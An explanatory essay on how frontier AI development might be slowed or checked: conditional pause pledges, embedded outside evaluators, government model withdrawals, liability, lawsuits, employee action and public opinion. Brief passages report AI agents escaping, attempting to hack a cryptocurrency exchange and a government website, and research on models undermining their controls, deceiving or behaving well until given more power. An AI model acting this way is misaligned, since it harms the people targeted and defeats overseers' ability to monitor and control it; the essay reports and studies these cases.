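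Publishing the figures may matter more than which measure companies choose. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep to a common pace only if they can see each other's progress. OpenAI and Anthropic have now each given the other a partial view of their progress.

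### Promises that depend on rivals

Häggström complains that Anthropic won't adopt the 60- to 90-day wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a similar condition. The April 2025 version allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. But if companies follow rules like this, the least careful one can cause the others to lower their standards.

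In a trust dilemma, it is reasonable for a company to promise to stop if the others do. But every company can sincerely make that promise without any of them stopping. Somebody has to bring them together, and Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are generally suspect under competition law.

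A company could instead stop alone and tell everyone why. Supporters, including Häggström, call this SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it. If the leading company were three months ahead and stopped for good, that would directly delay the frontier by about three months at most. Stopping would do much more good if it persuaded governments or other companies to act, but nobody has tried it, so there is no evidence of how they would respond.

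Companies have copied each other when they had to give up little. After Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the access of an employee, Altman promised the same, and Anthropic published its perplexity figures after OpenAI did. This supports Amodei's idea of a "Race to the Top", at least for openness. As of 5 December, no company had matched Anthropic's 14-day wait, which had been public for less than a week.

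### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could correct the central mistake in deliberate development, the builder's false belief that its system is safe, because they have less incentive to believe it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to examiners who work inside banks, and says they should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Amodei sees them as the way to verify any promise to slow down.

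The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | What it may see | For how long | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee can | Ongoing | Its own conclusions, with redactions by Anthropic |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | Four months | Public reports, including an account of the limits on its work |
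| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | Its findings on how good those tests are |

METR's first reports show what outsiders can learn when they have access to a company's private data. In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic discussed the danger that its models might automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider could hardly have reached that conclusion without access to Anthropic's private data.

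However, readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is sensible because publishing a better training method would help everyone build dangerous AI faster. METR was at least able to disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

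Sam Altman promised outside assessors "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. The programme may satisfy the weaker commitment in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

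The narrower projects may still answer important questions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its staff will study whether training rewards models for undermining the controls on them or their successors, and whether anyone could detect this in the models' reasoning. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and manipulation. If those tests are flawed, every decision OpenAI bases on them may be wrong in the same way.

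Outsiders can also catch problems without any special access. In September Transluce reported signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange, on the same weekend as the escape that OpenAI disclosed. It also reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Department of Education website. But such investigations cover only what agents do on the public internet, so they would miss a system that behaved well until its developers gave it more power.

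The evaluators check and report, but the company decides whether to continue. A bank examiner's findings matter because a regulator can punish the bank or close it. METR can only hope its findings persuade Anthropic or reach somebody with more power.

### When the government steps in

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it is not intended to require licences. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's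 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

The withdrawal lasted only 19 days, but it is the clearest recent case of an outside body making a frontier company do something it had not chosen to do. It also shows that a government can act without a new law. But as a deterrent to building prepotent AI it has a large gap, because a company that takes a model off the market can still train a stronger one or use its models to do AI research. If a system became prepotent inside the company, a government check 30 days before release would come too late.

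Companies also can't stay within limits they don't know. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A company that doesn't know what provoked the June order may conclude that it should avoid annoying officials, rather than that it should avoid dangerous AI.

Amodei wants Congress to give the government the power to block releases and internal training, with a clear procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. He would still rather have officials make those judgements than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. He is also more hopeful than Amodei about capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could enforce such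 a cap without first deciding whether a particular model was safe.

State laws mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for each violation. A company that expects to earn billions from its next model won't give it up to avoid a fine of that size, but regulators and customers may learn from the reports about problems they would otherwise have missed.

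### Why nobody can sue after extinction

Companies are usually careful with dangerous products partly because injured people can sue them. This cannot work for misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI), since human extinction would leave no court, claimant or company. A disaster short of extinction could still cause far more damage than the company could pay for. Once the possible damages exceed everything the company owns, a worse disaster costs its owners nothing extra.

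Tan proposes liability as a deterrent. The size of a shared catastrophe does not affect the choice of companies in the "suicide region", but a penalty does, because only the company that deployed the unsafe system pays it.

In the earlier example of Tan's model, the system had an 80% chance of being aligned, and a company was better off by 1.4 if it deployed first. If the company must pay a penalty whenever its system turns out to be unsafe, each unit of penalty lowers that advantage by 0.2, so a penalty of 7 removes it. But this assumes somebody can always collect. If half of all disasters left no one alive, the penalty for the other half would have to be 14 to remove the advantage, and a company worth 5 could not pay that.

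To deter companies from risking extinction, then, the law has to make them pay before it happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should award extra damages when AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a court decided that an incident had a one in a million chance of killing everyone. If each of eight billion lives were valued at $10 million, the extra damages would be $80 billion, which would frighten any company. At a chance of one in a thousand, they would be $80 trillion, which no company could pay. Courts would also struggle to agree on such small probabilities. Compulsory insurance has a similar difficulty, but an insurer has to estimate the risk before the company takes it.

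A court can also order a company to stop. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco on 12 November to block further development of the most advanced models by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

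A court order to stop would avoid the problem of collecting damages, and it would bind five competitors at once. But courts are slow, and the case has not yet changed what the companies build. A judge may also doubt that consumer law was meant to settle whether humanity should build superintelligence. The case could make executives more reluctant to speak about the danger, since anything they say may become evidence against them.

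### Researchers who object

Frontier companies depend on a fairly small number of researchers, who can easily find other jobs. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September led a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, to agree with him publicly, but it did not stop Anthropic from building. When a single researcher resigns, the effect is mainly to inform the public, and the company loses a critic as well as an engineer.

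Employees have more influence when they act together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, but other companies, including Palantir, took over the work. The same could happen if workers at only one AI company protested, so staff at several companies have a reason to act together. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier companies signed the letter about losing control, according to Constantin, though signing a letter is much easier than refusing to work.

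Employees can also push in the opposite direction. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many of them owned a stake in the company and would have lost money if it had collapsed.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information, and said the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three researchers said they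 feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the dispute shows how much evaluators depend on employees. An evaluator who doesn't know which experiment went wrong has to learn that from someone who does, and people who fear for their jobs will say less. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors, published five weeks after the dismissals, include a section on discussions with employees. How freely employees talk to the assessors will depend partly on why they think their three colleagues were dismissed.

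### Directors, shareholders and voters

In principle, a company's directors can stop it from building anything. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay the release of a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company, can choose a majority of its directors. Both companies are public benefit corporations, so their directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But under the law of Delaware, where both are registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors who fail to do so.

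The events of 2023 suggest that a board's legal powers are weaker than they look. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff or its main investor. A board that wanted to halt work on a prepotent system would need to explain its reasons convincingly and have enough support to stay in place past the first week. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the directors could not overrule him for long.

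Shareholders generally want their company to sell its products sooner. The Straits Times cites investor pressure as one reason Anthropic's waiting period is shorter than the one Amodei recommends. But Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, and a six-week delay is short, so this shows only that a short delay did not drive investors away. A promise never to build prepotent AI could affect the price much more, if investors are paying for the chance that Anthropic will build it.

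The public is more cautious than investors. When Gallup asked American adults in spring 2025 to choose between two policies, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and "until proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with, but Gallup also found a large majority in favor of caution with a milder question.

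Public opinion affects a company only when people act on it, for example by voting. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them, according to Political Wire. CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states. Opponents mostly objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Such votes make computing power more expensive and slower to build, which delays prepotent AI whatever the voters' reasons, but companies can often build in another town. National politicians can do more, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift.

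### A company that believes it is the safest

Suppose a company thinks its system has a 2% chance of being unsafe, when the true figure is 20%. It will then expect the penalty of 7, which should have removed its reason to deploy first, to cost it only 0.14 on average instead of 1.4. The same mistake that makes the company dangerous also makes it underestimate the expected cost of the penalty. A charge that an insurer or regulator sets in advance would avoid this problem, because the company would have to pay it whatever it believed about its system.

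Voluntary limits have the same weakness. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but the people who would have to conclude this have spent years acting on the belief that it can be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Employees and directors who share this confidence are unlikely to stop the company either.

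Evaluators could weaken a company's belief that it is safer than its rivals. METR is the only evaluator on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists, so it may be able to learn whether either company is safer than the other. If it found that their systems were about equally dangerous, neither company could justify hurrying by saying the other was more dangerous. METR could publish that comparison without revealing how either company trains its models, if both companies allowed it.

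A sincere company has the least reason to resist a rule that also binds its competitors, because the rule would stop a worse builder from taking its place. OpenAI argues that companies need shared rules so that the cautious ones don't fall behind, and Amodei has asked for legislation. An American law could remove this worry about American competitors, but a company that mainly fears China would still want to hurry unless an agreement with China covered its rivals there too.

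The rule would also have to apply before a system is finished. In June the government made Anthropic take two models off the market. Amodei wants Congress to create a power to block training and internal use, but that is still only a proposal. Without it, a company that is sure of its own safety work can train a prepotent system and start using it before anyone outside has the right to stop it.
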